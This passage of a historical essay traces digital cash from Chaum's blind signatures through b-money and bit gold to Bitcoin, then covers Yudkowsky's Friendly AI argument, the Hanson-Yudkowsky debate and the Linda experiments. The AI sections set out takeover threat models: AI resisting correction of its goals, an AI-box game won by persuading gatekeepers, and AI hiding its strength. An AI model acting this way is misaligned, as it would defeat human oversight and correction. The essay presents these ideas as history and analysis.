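2. She cubes the blinding factor, which gives 125, or 26 modulo 33. She multiplies this by the note number. The result is 104, or 5 modulo 33, and she sends this 5 to the bank.
3. The bank takes a dollar from her account, raises 5 to the 7th power, which is 14 modulo 33, and returns the 14.
4. Alice divides out the blinding factor. Modulo 33, dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 20, because 5 × 20 = 100 leaves a remainder of 1. Since 14 × 20 = 280, she gets 16.
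5. Alice pays with the pair 4 and 16. The shop cubes 16, gets 4,096, and finds that the remainder is 4. The signature is valid, and the shop sends the pair to the bank.

Alice can remove the disguise because of the cubing in step 2. When the bank raises 4 × 5³ to the 7th power, it obtains 4⁷ × 5²¹, which is 4⁷ × 5. Alice removes the 5 and is left with 4⁷, or 16, the same number the bank would have produced if she had shown it the 4.

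The bank's record of the withdrawal contains 5 and 14, while the shop deposits 4 and 16. The bank cannot connect the two pairs without the blinding factor. If another customer's note, with the number 2, arrived on the same day, the bank could not rule out that Alice had withdrawn it, since a blinding factor of 13 would also have turned 2 into 5. For each of the 20 possible note numbers that have no factor in common with 33, exactly one blinding factor would have produced a 5. If Alice chose hers at random, the bank therefore learns nothing about her note from the 5.

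No amount of computing power changes this, which is why Chaum called the notes "unconditionally untraceable". Their protection against forgery is weaker. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7, so a real bank needs a number too large to factor. Real notes must also follow a recognisable pattern, or a forger could pick 16 at random, cube it and present 4 as a signed note.

Blinding also hides only the link between the two records. If only one customer withdraws a dollar in the morning and a shop deposits a dollar an hour later, the bank can make a good guess at who spent it. The bank must still check every note against its list of spent ones. For small purchases, Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor devised notes that a shop could accept without calling the bank. Such a note reveals nothing about the payer unless they spend it twice, which exposes their account.

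By 1992 DigiCash had equipped two office buildings in Amsterdam so that copiers, cash registers and coffee machines accepted digital notes. The company later failed. Chaum's system needed a bank to issue and redeem the notes, so it could spread only if banks wanted it.

### Digital cash in *Extropy*

Finney's *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash* brought Chaum's work to the extropians in issue 10 of their magazine, published in early 1993. It described three layers of protection, each of which needed the one before. The first was public-key cryptography, which would protect the contents of mail by letting anyone encrypt a message that only the recipient could read. The second was a chain of remailers, which would hide who was writing to whom. A sender could encrypt a message several times, like putting it in nested envelopes, and each remailer would open one envelope and forward the rest.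 One honest remailer in the chain would be enough to protect the sender. The third layer was electronic money, which would be pointless without remailers because an email containing an anonymous electronic note would still carry the payer's address.

Finney contributed the political case. He added nothing to the cryptography, and called the blinding step "too complex to describe here". He objected to the usual remedy for surveillance, which was a law restricting what companies could do with data. He argued that governments enforced such laws badly and tended to exempt themselves, and that extropians would not accept the restrictions on private conduct. At the end he invited readers to join the mailing list where people were building remailers, and told them how to reach it. The article is strong evidence of a link between the two groups, since it shows a cypherpunk explaining the programme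 in the extropians' own magazine.

Chaum had wanted to make payments private, and Finney had assumed that notes would usually stand for dollars. According to Reason, the writers in the 1995 digital cash issue turned to the question of who should issue money. The issue's cover showed a banknote for "Fifteen Hayeks" from the "Virtual Bank of Extropolis". The software engineer Mark Grant argued that digital cash would let anyone become a bank and suggested backing a currency with cocaine. Max More summarised Hayek's *The Denationalisation of Money*, which argues that private currencies should compete. More wrote that governments had been able to enforce their monopoly on money because banks were easy to find and close, and that anonymous digital money would make enforcement much harder.

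More thus gave digital cash a second purpose, protection against inflation. He did not explain how a private currency could stay scarce without a bank behind it. Keeping it scarce required a different technique, which came from attempts to stop junk email.

### b-money and bit gold

In 1997 the cypherpunk Adam Back proposed hashcash, which makes the sender of an email do a small computation first. The sender looks for a number that, when a standard function scrambles it together with the recipient's address, gives a result beginning with a set number of binary zeros. The only way to find one is by trial and error. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts on average, but the recipient can check the answer in a single step. The computation is trivial for someone sending one email but heavy for someone sending a million. Such a result is called a proof of work, and unlike other digital files,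 it can't be produced without computational effort.

Wei Dai, a recent computer science graduate, announced b-money on the cypherpunks' mailing list in November 1998. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *B-money*, the proposal was part of discussions on the list about other uses for hashcash. Dai acknowledged Tim May's influence in the opening words of *b-money*, "I am fascinated by Tim May's crypto-anarchy". Dai wanted to show how a community of untraceable people could cooperate without a government to provide money or enforce contracts.

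In b-money, every participant keeps a record of how much money each pseudonym holds. Anyone can create money by publishing the solution to a costly computation. If the work takes 100 hours on the most economical computer, and 100 hours of computing cost as much as three standard baskets of goods, everyone credits the solver with three units. To pay someone, a participant broadcasts a signed message, and everyone updates the two balances. Each party to a contract deposits the most it might owe in damages. In Dai's example, the seller deposits 1,000 units, the buyer 200 and the arbitrator 500, so 1,700 units stay locked up until the contract ends.

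Dai called this first version impractical because it only works if every message reaches everyone at the same time. In his second version, a smaller group of servers keeps the accounts, and each server puts down a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. Rosenthal (2019), in *Finn Brunton's "Digital Cash"*, quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Jeremy Clark, who criticize both Dai and Szabo for not clearly settling what happens when the servers disagree. A majority vote is not enough, because on an open network one person can pose as many servers and outvote the honest ones.

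Nick Szabo's bit gold, like b-money, creates scarcity through computation. *Bit Gold* compares the strings of bits this produces to precious metals, which are valuable partly because they are expensive to produce. Each string is a proof of work that supplies the puzzle for the next, so the strings form a chain. Several independent services timestamp each string, and a public registry records who owns it. The timestamp matters because computers get faster. A string from an earlier year may have taken far more computation to make than a similar one from today, so the strings differ in value like collector's items. Szabo expected dealers to combine them into bundles of roughly equal value. Hal Finney built a variant in which a secure computer exchanged proofs of work for reusable tokens.

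*B-money (And BitTorrent)*, a chapter of *The Genesis Book*, places Szabo and Dai in both the extropian and the cypherpunk communities and dates Szabo's first description of bit gold to a few weeks before Dai's description of b-money. Szabo had worked at DigiCash. He was also one of the forecasters in the digital cash issue of *Extropy*, so he very probably knew More's argument. He too named inflation as the worst danger to money, but he could have taken that view from Hayek or from the news. His essay on bit gold mentions neither *Extropy* nor Hayek, so the magazine's influence on the design is an inference.

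### What Bitcoin's inventor knew

Bitcoin solved the problem of disagreement among servers. Its network groups payments into blocks, each of which refers to the one before and requires a proof of work. When two versions of the history conflict, everyone accepts the chain that took the most work. An attacker gains nothing by inventing false identities, because influence depends on computing power. To change an old payment, an attacker would have to redo its block and all the later ones faster than the honest participants can add new ones.

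| System | Who creates the money | Who prevents double spending | How it protects payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaum's digital cash | A bank, against deposits | The bank, with a list of spent notes | Blind signatures |
| b-money | Anyone who solves a costly problem | All participants, or servers with deposits | Pseudonyms on an untraceable network |
| Bit gold | Anyone who solves a costly problem | A registry spread over several servers | No separate mechanism |
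| Bitcoin | Those who add blocks to the chain | The whole network, by the chain with the most work | Pseudonyms, but with all payments public |

The surviving emails show that the inventors did not each build on the previous design, although the designs form a neat sequence. On 20 August 2008 Satoshi Nakamoto wrote to Back to check a citation of hashcash. By then Nakamoto had a complete draft of the bitcoin paper and had nearly finished the program. Back pointed out the similarity to Dai's b-money. Nakamoto replied the next day that he had not known of Dai's page, but that "my ideas start from exactly that point". A day later Nakamoto asked Dai when the page had appeared and guessed 2006, eight years too late. *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails* reproduces that message and Dai's reply.

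Hashcash is therefore a documented source of Bitcoin. The Bitcoin paper also cites b-money, but if Nakamoto was telling the truth, b-money had no part in the design. Bitcoin Magazine's *How did Satoshi think of bitcoin?* presented the earlier projects as steps towards the invention. After the emails to Back came out, the magazine added a note that the article's central claim was "not historically accurate" but still a helpful way to think about Bitcoin's origin. The article may help someone learning how Bitcoin works, but it isn't evidence that Bitcoin was derived from those projects.

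There is less evidence that Nakamoto drew on bit gold. Nakamoto's paper does not cite it. Dai concluded that Nakamoto had not known of it, since Nakamoto described Bitcoin to him as an expansion of b-money and never mentioned Szabo. In 2010 Nakamoto named both b-money and bit gold as forerunners, according to The Bitcoin Annotated's *Bit Gold*, but by then Nakamoto had had two years to hear about bit gold from others.

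Bitcoin does not use Chaum's blinding method. When a reader of the Cryptography mailing list assumed that the new system used blinded records, Nakamoto corrected him in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*: "there's no blinding". Anyone who connects a Bitcoin address to a real person can read that person's payments in the public ledger. Bitcoin therefore offers less privacy than Chaum had offered in the 1980s, although privacy was what first brought the cypherpunks to digital cash. Bitcoin comes closer to More's aim of 1995. In *Bitcoin open source implementation of P2P currency*, Nakamoto complained that people had to trust central banks "not to debase the currency". But that complaint is far older than the extropians, and Nakamoto did not credit them with it.

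Several of Bitcoin's parts came from researchers who were neither extropians nor cypherpunks, so a history based only on those groups' mailing lists would leave them out. Rosenthal points out that in 1992, five years before hashcash, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to perform a computation for each email. Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta described a chain of time-stamped records in 1991.

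If Nakamoto was a cypherpunk under another name, the group gave Bitcoin its creator as well as an idea. Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026), notes that the most popular candidates, including Finney, Back, Szabo and Dai, come from cypherpunk circles and that all the evidence is indirect. In April 2026 the *New York Times* pointed to Back, though Bordoloi (2026), in *The Ghost in the Crypto Machine*, thought the case might be inconclusive. If the newspaper was right, Back wrote both sides of the August 2008 correspondence, which could then no longer serve as the best evidence that Nakamoto had not known about b-money.

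Comparisons of writing style have not established who Nakamoto is. The Bitcoin Institute, an online archive, tested the five most-cited candidates against a collection of 12,739 authors. Szabo's writing was the closest of the five to Nakamoto's, but 594 other authors in the collection were closer.

### Two histories of the same people

Historians also disagree about how much the extropians had to do with the cypherpunks. In 2021 Craig Jarvis, a security strategist working on a doctorate at Royal Holloway, University of London, published a study of the cypherpunks' mailing list from 1992 to 1998. The archive holds over 98,000 posts by at least a thousand contributors, but about 200 people wrote most of them. Jarvis profiled 40 members, a fifth of that core. He chose the most active first, then added quieter members who mattered to the group's ideas or history, or who connected it to the wider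 digital rights movement. To find them he analysed the first 4,500 posts, sampled later discussions and consulted earlier histories. He could not find every fact about every member, so the figures below cover different parts of the sample.

| Subject | Members with data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Age at the start of 1993 | 22 | Average 33.7, from 20 to 57 |
| Home | 36 | All but Assange in the United States; 10 confirmed on the west coast and 13 on the east |
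| Education | 24 | 12 bachelor's degrees, 6 master's degrees, 4 law doctorates, 2 PhDs |
| Employment | Not stated | 20 in technology, 5 in law, 2 students, the rest in various fields |
| Politics | 26 | Mostly libertarian |

Jarvis classified the 40 by skill rather than employer, and counted 35 as technologists and 23 as cryptographers. The historian Thomas Rid had estimated that only a tenth of the cypherpunks wrote code. Both could be right, since Jarvis deliberately chose the most active and influential members. His figures are therefore a poor guide to the hundreds who mostly read.

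Jarvis traced the group's ideas to libertarian and anarchist politics, the hacker ethic, the counterculture of the 1960s and science fiction, but did not list extropianism. The hacker ethic was the view, common among programmers since around 1960, that information should be free and that people should distrust central authority. The counterculture contributed a habit of protest. Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, had twice been arrested at demonstrations over nuclear weapons.

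In *Digital Cash*, Brunton (2019) instead follows the people who invented experimental money and treats their visions of the future as their reason for inventing it. Two chapters cover the extropians, one on their economics and the other on cryonics. In an interview for DW's *Real Sci-Fi* (2019), he described his main characters as "a small and closely woven community", almost all of them white men in the computer industry who lived in the same four or five postal districts.

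Jarvis's map does not fit that description, since more of his confirmed members lived on the east coast than on the west. But Brunton and Jarvis counted different people. Brunton chose inventors and their friends, a group that will look close-knit, while Jarvis chose frequent posters to a list open to anyone with an email account. The small circle around San Francisco Bay existed alongside the scattered list.

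Jarvis's failure to mention the extropians is weaker evidence than it looks. He quotes Perry Metzger, who started the extropians' list, and Russell Whitaker, who invited both lists to the party before the first Extro conference, but identifies them only as cypherpunks. A study that sorts members by politics will record such people as libertarians, whether or not they also shared the extropian hope of living for centuries. The archive also has a gap from March to July 1995, close to when *Extropy* published its issue on digital cash.

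However, the dates support Jarvis on the origin of crypto anarchy, since May wrote his manifesto a few months before the first issue of *Extropy* appeared. He therefore cannot have got the doctrine from the extropians, although they may have given the cypherpunks members and an audience.

Brunton's case is stronger for the digital money of the later 1990s, and it includes a motive. According to Rosenthal's summary, people who expected to spend decades frozen needed a currency that would keep its value and reward whoever revived them. This would explain why extropians cared about inflation as well as privacy. But Dai presented b-money as a way to make crypto anarchy work, Szabo wrote about inflation and the cost of trusting banks, and Nakamoto about central banks. None of them mentioned cryonics when introducing their designs.

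## From hoping for the singularity to fearing it: Friendly AI

The cypherpunks read Vinge's "True Names" for its hidden identities and said little about the runaway artificial intelligence in it. On the extropians' list, AI was a regular subject, and by 1996 subscribers were discussing it as a danger to human survival. It is hard to establish how much earlier that discussion began, because the subscribers had agreed to keep the early list private. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, thought that publishing the messages from those years would require everyone's permission, which was nearly impossible to get. He wrote that the private period ended in 1998, but a reader found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong.

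Some subscribers soon wanted to discuss AI separately from other futurist topics. In September 1998, during a long argument about Vinge's singularity, one of them opened a separate list on the nature of "superintelligence" and how to achieve it. A reply in *Singularity mailing list* recommended another list, for people who wanted to prepare for the singularity and survive it.

### The Singularitarians and SL4

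In April 1999 Yudkowsky, then 19, started his own mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". In the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he called the extropians' list the new list's "original parent" and praised the intelligence of the people on it. He also passed on three complaints about the extropians' list: too little discussion of what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to act. Yudkowsky approved each member of the new list himself, and expected to lower the standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested.

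The rules barred discussion of "whether a future is desirable in principle" and nearly all discussion of ethics. People could discuss those topics on the extropians' list. So in 1999, Yudkowsky thought that asking whether superhuman AI would be good for people was a distraction from building it.

SL4 followed less than a year later. Its name comes from Yudkowsky's scale of "future shock", the writer Alvin Toffler's term for the distress caused by too much change in too short a time. The scale ranks people by the most extreme technology they can consider calmly.

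| Level | What a person at this level takes in stride | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | The average person |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | A reader of *Wired* magazine |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, interplanetary travel, major genetic engineering | A science fiction fan |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading minds into computers | An extropian |
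| SL4 | Superhuman intelligence and the end of life as we know it | A Singularitarian |

Foresight Institute's *yudkowskys scale of future shock levels* suggested that readers have probably found their level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones look "flaky". In October 2000, Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone took a person's shock level to be whatever fascinated them, when it was supposed to measure what no longer shocked them. He joked that by that standard New Agers were at about minus three, since pyramids still impressed them.

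The scale also explains why SL4 split off. According to a subscriber's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Yudkowsky had argued that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many levels above what they know. A discussion open to all levels keeps returning to whether the technology is possible. SL4 assumed it was, and in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky told newcomers in 2002 that the group preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". The separation was friendly, and in the same message he thanked the Extropy Institute for letting SL4 chat on its server. One drawback was that people who doubted the basic assumptions had less reason to join and challenge them.

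SL4's subscribers were sent a warning about human extinction within weeks of the list's start in February 2000. On 12 March, somebody sent the list a newspaper article about Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who feared that self-replicating machines and engineered organisms could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. A subscriber's reply to the article, dated 2 April 2000, confirms that SL4 began before 2001. Joy worried most about malicious individuals, while Yudkowsky would come to worry about the machines' own goals.

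### "We're here to build the superintelligence"

Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes its opening question: if computers double in speed every two years, what happens once AIs are doing the research? Yudkowsky reasoned that each doubling takes two years of work, and that AIs running on the computers they improve would do this work in half the time after each doubling. Once AIs match human researchers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the ones after that take six months, three months and so on. These intervals add up to no more than four years, so on paper, speed becomes infinite within that time. No physical computer could do that, but the calculation shows why Yudkowsky expected a sudden break rather than steady progress.

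On 1 January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, which he considered the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the singularity. He wrote that it was not speculation and that he intended to spend his life making it real. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By September he had declared much of the plan obsolete.

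That September Natasha Vita-More, a prominent extropian, asked whether the institute meant to study the coming singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." His answer is much better evidence of the institute's original purpose than any later history, because he gave it in reply to a direct question, within six weeks of founding the institute.

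The institute's tax return for 2000 gives a slightly different purpose, to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". An organisation normally completes a return after the year it covers, so the word "Friendly" may reflect what its founders thought in 2001. Both statements describe an organisation that planned to build superhuman AI itself. The institute still had this ambition after Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger. The blog post *The Singularity Institute* (2004) quotes the institute's description of itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Someone who expects others to build superhuman AI carelessly has a reason to try to build a safe one first.

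### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described his earlier reasoning in a series of autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias in September and October 2008. He had assumed that if there was a right answer about what ought to be done, a superhuman mind would find it and act on it. If there was no right answer, nothing would be lost by building the mind. Either way, he saw no reason to wait. He began designing goals for an AI only as a precaution, in case morality had no objective basis. To do this he had to think about morality more precisely than he ever had, which eventually undermined his belief that a superhuman mind would do what was right without being given such goals.

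These posts are recollections written up to twelve years after the events, but dated messages support their chronology. In a September 2000 thread on the extropians' list called "Why would AI want to be friendly?", Yudkowsky answered that the programmers had to get an AI right the first time, by designing one that was their friend and would help correct their mistakes. By then he had stopped treating the AI's goals as a subject for another list. But he was still confident that an AI clever enough to rewrite itself would either make no mistakes or know that it needed safeguards.

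In April 2001 Yudkowsky sent a draft of his solution to the extropians' list for comment. The finished work, *Creating Friendly AI*, appeared in June and runs to nearly 280 pages in a later edition. In it, Yudkowsky argued that people resent orders, crave power and deceive themselves because those traits helped their ancestors to compete, whereas an AI would have none of them unless somebody put them there. He therefore thought it wrong to design an AI as if it were a prisoner trying to escape. For the same reason, an AI would not be kind unless somebody designed it to be.

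The main idea of Yudkowsky's design is that an AI should treat its instructions as evidence of what its programmers were trying to say. If a programmer types a goal incorrectly, an AI that takes the text as the definition of what is good has no reason to accept a correction, since by that definition there is no mistake. An AI that treats the text as evidence can be uncertain about its own goals and would treat a correction as useful information. Drexler, the extropians' best-known engineer, was among the first to admire the work. In an endorsement printed at the front of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, he praised it for beginning to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future".

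In 2008 Yudkowsky judged that in 2001 he had still been defending his old plan, with new arguments whenever an old one failed. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places the change between 2000 and 2003. By then he had concluded that an AI built to his first plans could have killed everyone. In December 2004 he told SL4 that he had once been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences, so he had reversed his view more than three years before he told the story on Overcoming Bias. Earlier in 2004 he had proposed a new goal for a superhuman AI, called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The proposal no longer relied on the AI to discover a morality independent of human beings.

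### The argument and the early objections

Yudkowsky's mature argument has five main premises.

1. Intelligence is the ability to find actions that lead to a given result. A description of this ability leaves open which result the mind is after, just as a description of a chess engine's skill would still apply if someone programmed it to lose as fast as possible.
2. A mind judges its options by the goals it already has. It may learn exactly what people consider good and still have no reason to do it. It will also usually refuse to change its goals, because the change would make its present goals less likely to succeed.
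3. Human kindness has particular causes, among them a long evolution in small groups of relatives and allies. A machine does not share that history, so its makers must get kindness into it some other way.
4. Most goals leave no room for people if a powerful enough mind pursues them without limit, because people occupy land and use energy and matter that would serve almost any other purpose.
5. A mind much more capable than its makers could prevent them from correcting it, so they need to get the goals right beforehand.

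The second premise did most to change Yudkowsky's mind, because his old plan depended on the machine being motivated by whatever moral truth it discovered. Philosophers who believe that nobody can fully understand a moral truth without being motivated by it will reject this premise. The third premise has become more complicated since language models began to learn from human writing, which gives them detailed knowledge of what people value. That makes it easier to tell a machine what is good, but according to the second premise, it doesn't guarantee that the machine will be motivated by it.

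The simplest of several objections raised before 2004 was that the machine could be locked up. Yudkowsky asked in the September 2000 thread whether calling some objects "locks" and "guards" meant that a superintelligence was really locked and guarded. In 2002 he tried to show the weakness of confinement with a game played over text chat, in which he played an imprisoned AI and tried to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper to let it out. He succeeded with Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, and with Carl Shulman in 2005. He kept the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot judge how he did it. Three successes in a game without real consequences are weak evidence of how often trained guards would give in, but they do count against the claim that nobody would.

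Another subscriber objected that one does not hand a three-year-old the controls to nuclear bombs. Yudkowsky answered, "we don't have a choice". He meant that someone would build such a machine in any case, which was an assumption about other people's behaviour, not about how minds work. In October 2000 Damien Broderick, a science fiction writer, raised a doubt he did not share himself. He expected mainstream AI researchers to find the work premature, like fitting a horse-drawn buggy with a windscreen for breaking the sound barrier. Yudkowsky replied that he would worry "the day they build a self-improving horse and buggy". His point was that most machines improve only as fast as their designers can improve them, which leaves time to add safety features later, but a machine that improves itself might not leave that time.

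The most persistent early critic was Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, who agreed that superhuman AI could be dangerous. In a 2003 critique, to which Yudkowsky replied on SL4, he wrote that the institute had failed to see the importance of politics in making AI safe. *Creating Friendly AI* had expressed little hope that Congress could write workable rules. Hibbard drafted an enforceable regulation and accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process. He also recalls in *SIAI critique* that one of the institute's defenders said its guidelines were for minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered that "values can only be derived from values", which is close to the second premise, the institute's own central insight.

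Hibbard proposed giving machines their values by training them to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, and then to promote it. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI rewarded for smiles might fill the universe with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a machine cleverer than people would hardly confuse a tiny picture with a happy person. Later research gives Yudkowsky some support. Image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs often fail badly on images designed by another program to fool them, and an AI searching for the easiest way to score highly would be looking for such failures. But this shows a risk in a particular method of training, and a better recogniser would reduce it.

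### How much of it was new

Muehlhauser, who was then running the Singularity Institute, published his timeline partly to reduce "unwarranted hero worship". The timeline lists new ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, starting in 1863 and ending in 1993, when Yudkowsky was 14 or younger. Most of Yudkowsky's later arguments have a predecessor there.

| Idea | Early source in the timeline |
|---|---|
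| Machines could surpass people and take their place | Samuel Butler, 1863 |
| Machines that follow a benevolent rule too literally could ruin human life | Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", 1947 |
| A machine could design a better machine, leading to an "explosion" | I. J. Good, 1959, with a near-statement by John von Neumann in 1949 |
| The machines must receive the aim of serving people | Good, 1959 |
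| Switching the machine off may fail, so its motives matter most | Good, 1970 |
| An AI might hide its strength until it is ready to act | Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, 1977 |
| People might build the machine first and ask it to solve ethics | Good, 1982 |
| Confinement will fail because a faster mind will talk its way out | Vinge, 1993 |

Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, came closest to anticipating Yudkowsky's argument. In 1959, twenty years before Yudkowsky was born, he wrote that the outcome could be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This implies that intelligence would not supply that aim by itself, which is the core of the argument, although Good did not set out its premises. In 1982 he also anticipated the hope that Yudkowsky later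 abandoned, that a machine might work out ethics for its makers.

The timeline has weaknesses as a test of originality. Muehlhauser looked for earlier versions of ideas he already considered important, and described some of them in later vocabulary, which can make a plot twist in a novel look like a theory. One reader accused him of leaving out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked for criticisms of these ideas from before 1993, and nobody in the discussion produced one, though the reader reasonably replied that people rarely write against a view before it becomes popular. An earlier date also doesn't show influence, since Yudkowsky could have reached one of Good's conclusions independently.

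Vinge, however, is a documented influence on the extropians, whose list had discussed his singularity at length by 1998. Another predecessor in the timeline, Hans Moravec, wrote for *Extropy*. In 1988 he granted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but thought that people had to build them anyway, because a less capable culture would eventually fall to a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster. The extropians were thus already familiar with the idea of superhuman AI and knew that it could be dangerous. Yudkowsky added a detailed attempt to design safe goals, and an organisation whose only purpose was to build an AI with those goals. His first critics were extropians.

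### The debate with Hanson

The fifth premise depends heavily on speed. If AI improves slowly, people can correct one version's mistakes in the next, but if one AI overtakes everybody within days, its first goals may be permanent. Extropians were already arguing about this in 1998, when Yudkowsky wrote *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* in reply to Max More and Robin Hanson. He granted in it that an AI's improvement could stall, "quite possibly exactly at human intelligence levels", and that More could be right. In October 2000 Yudkowsky tried to persuade Ben Goertzel, who expected AI to grow slowly within a human economy, that designing for the faster case was at least sensible. By May 2003, according to Hibbard on SL4, Goertzel regarded the disagreement between believers in a "hard" and a "soft" takeoff as the key to the whole quarrel with Hibbard.

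When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, they were continuing an argument they had begun ten years earlier on the extropians' list. This is one of the firmest examples of the rationalists inheriting a debate from the extropians, because the same two people argued about the same question and texts from both exchanges survive. The institute later published the posts, together with a live debate from 2011, as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for the sound of an AI suddenly taking off.

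Hanson expected rapid progress. He noted that the world economy had doubled roughly every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But he expected this growth to be spread across the economy, as it had been before. He argued that innovations usually consist of many small improvements, which rivals buy, copy or steal before anyone gets far ahead. A mind also needs an enormous stock of particular knowledge, which no small team could produce alone. With many AIs of similar strength, law and trade might restrain each of them, and the goals of any single one would matter much less. Hanson also thought that detailed computer copies of human brains would probably come before AI designed from scratch.

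Yudkowsky thought that economic history was a poor guide because the human brain had stayed almost the same throughout it. People had improved their tools but could not redesign their own minds. An AI could, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He compared this process to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one further neutron on average, and grows if it releases slightly more. He also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of human brains and broadly similar in structure, but who have built nothing like a city. This suggested that a modest change in a mind can have enormous effects. Hanson attributed much of the human advantage to culture, which lets people accumulate and share discoveries. If he was right, the comparison with chimpanzees supports gradual growth among many minds at least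 as well as a leap by one.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later identified the key issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. His 1996 calculation assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the intervals shrink more slowly, from two years to eighteen months and then to about thirteen and a half, and they add up to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much, every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion. If each takes three times as much, progress slows down. The outcome could therefore be anything from a sudden takeover to a gradual slowdown, depending on a quantity that neither man could measure in 2008.

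Events up to December 2026 bear on several of their disagreements. Hanson was right that progress would involve many organisations. Several companies have models of similar strength and quickly adopt one another's methods, and no small team has overtaken the world from a basement. Training the best models requires very large investments in data centres. He was also right that knowledge would be important, since modern models depend on vast amounts of human writing. But he had admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, whereas the successful systems learned their facts through fairly simple general methods, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Hanson was also wrong about which technology would come first, since nobody has copied a human brain into a computer.

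The evidence on self-improvement is less conclusive. AI systems now do a considerable part of the work of developing their successors, so the feedback Yudkowsky described in 1996 has begun. But people still direct much of the research, and new models need new hardware and long training runs. The improvement so far has taken years and has been visible to the public, which counts against a sudden leap from a low level of ability. Yudkowsky, however, had in mind AI that could do all of the research itself, and the progress so far does not settle what would happen then.

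## Removing cognitive bias: Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the training of reason

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI on a blog whose stated subject was cognitive bias. The blog drew on heuristics and biases, the branch of psychology that Kahneman and Tversky founded. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. When people judge how probable something is, they often judge something easier instead, such as how typical it seems or how quickly examples come to mind. These shortcuts usually work well, but when they fail, they tend to mislead nearly everyone in the same direction.

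### The Linda problem

In the best-known demonstration, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictitious woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia. Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They then asked the students which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of them.

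That answer breaks one of the simplest laws of probability, that adding a detail cannot make a description more likely. Suppose that 1,000 women fit Linda's description and 20 of them are bank tellers. Even if 19 of those 20 are feminists, there are still more bank tellers than feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy and argued that people make it because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller. They had one group rank eight statements by how well they fitted Linda, and another group of students rank them by probability. The average ranks correlated at 0.98, which is almost perfect agreement.

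The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a teller who was not a feminist, which would make their answer sensible. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked the question in several other ways.

| Form of the question | Respondents | Share who favoured the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
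| Rate them, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

The clearer wording cut the error rate from 82% to 57%, so misreading probably explains part of the original result, but more than half of the students still made the mistake. Collins reproduces another reply to the objection in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. In one version of the experiment, nobody saw both statements, so nobody could contrast the plain bank teller with the feminist one. The feminist bank teller was still ranked as more probable on average, at 3.3 against 4.4, where 1 meant most probable.

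Some psychologists object that in ordinary speech "probable" can simply mean "plausible". The betting question avoids the word, and so does a test in which Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 for picking a sequence of colours that turned up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die. The die had four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence cannot turn up unless the shorter one does, but it looks more like the work of a mostly green die. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

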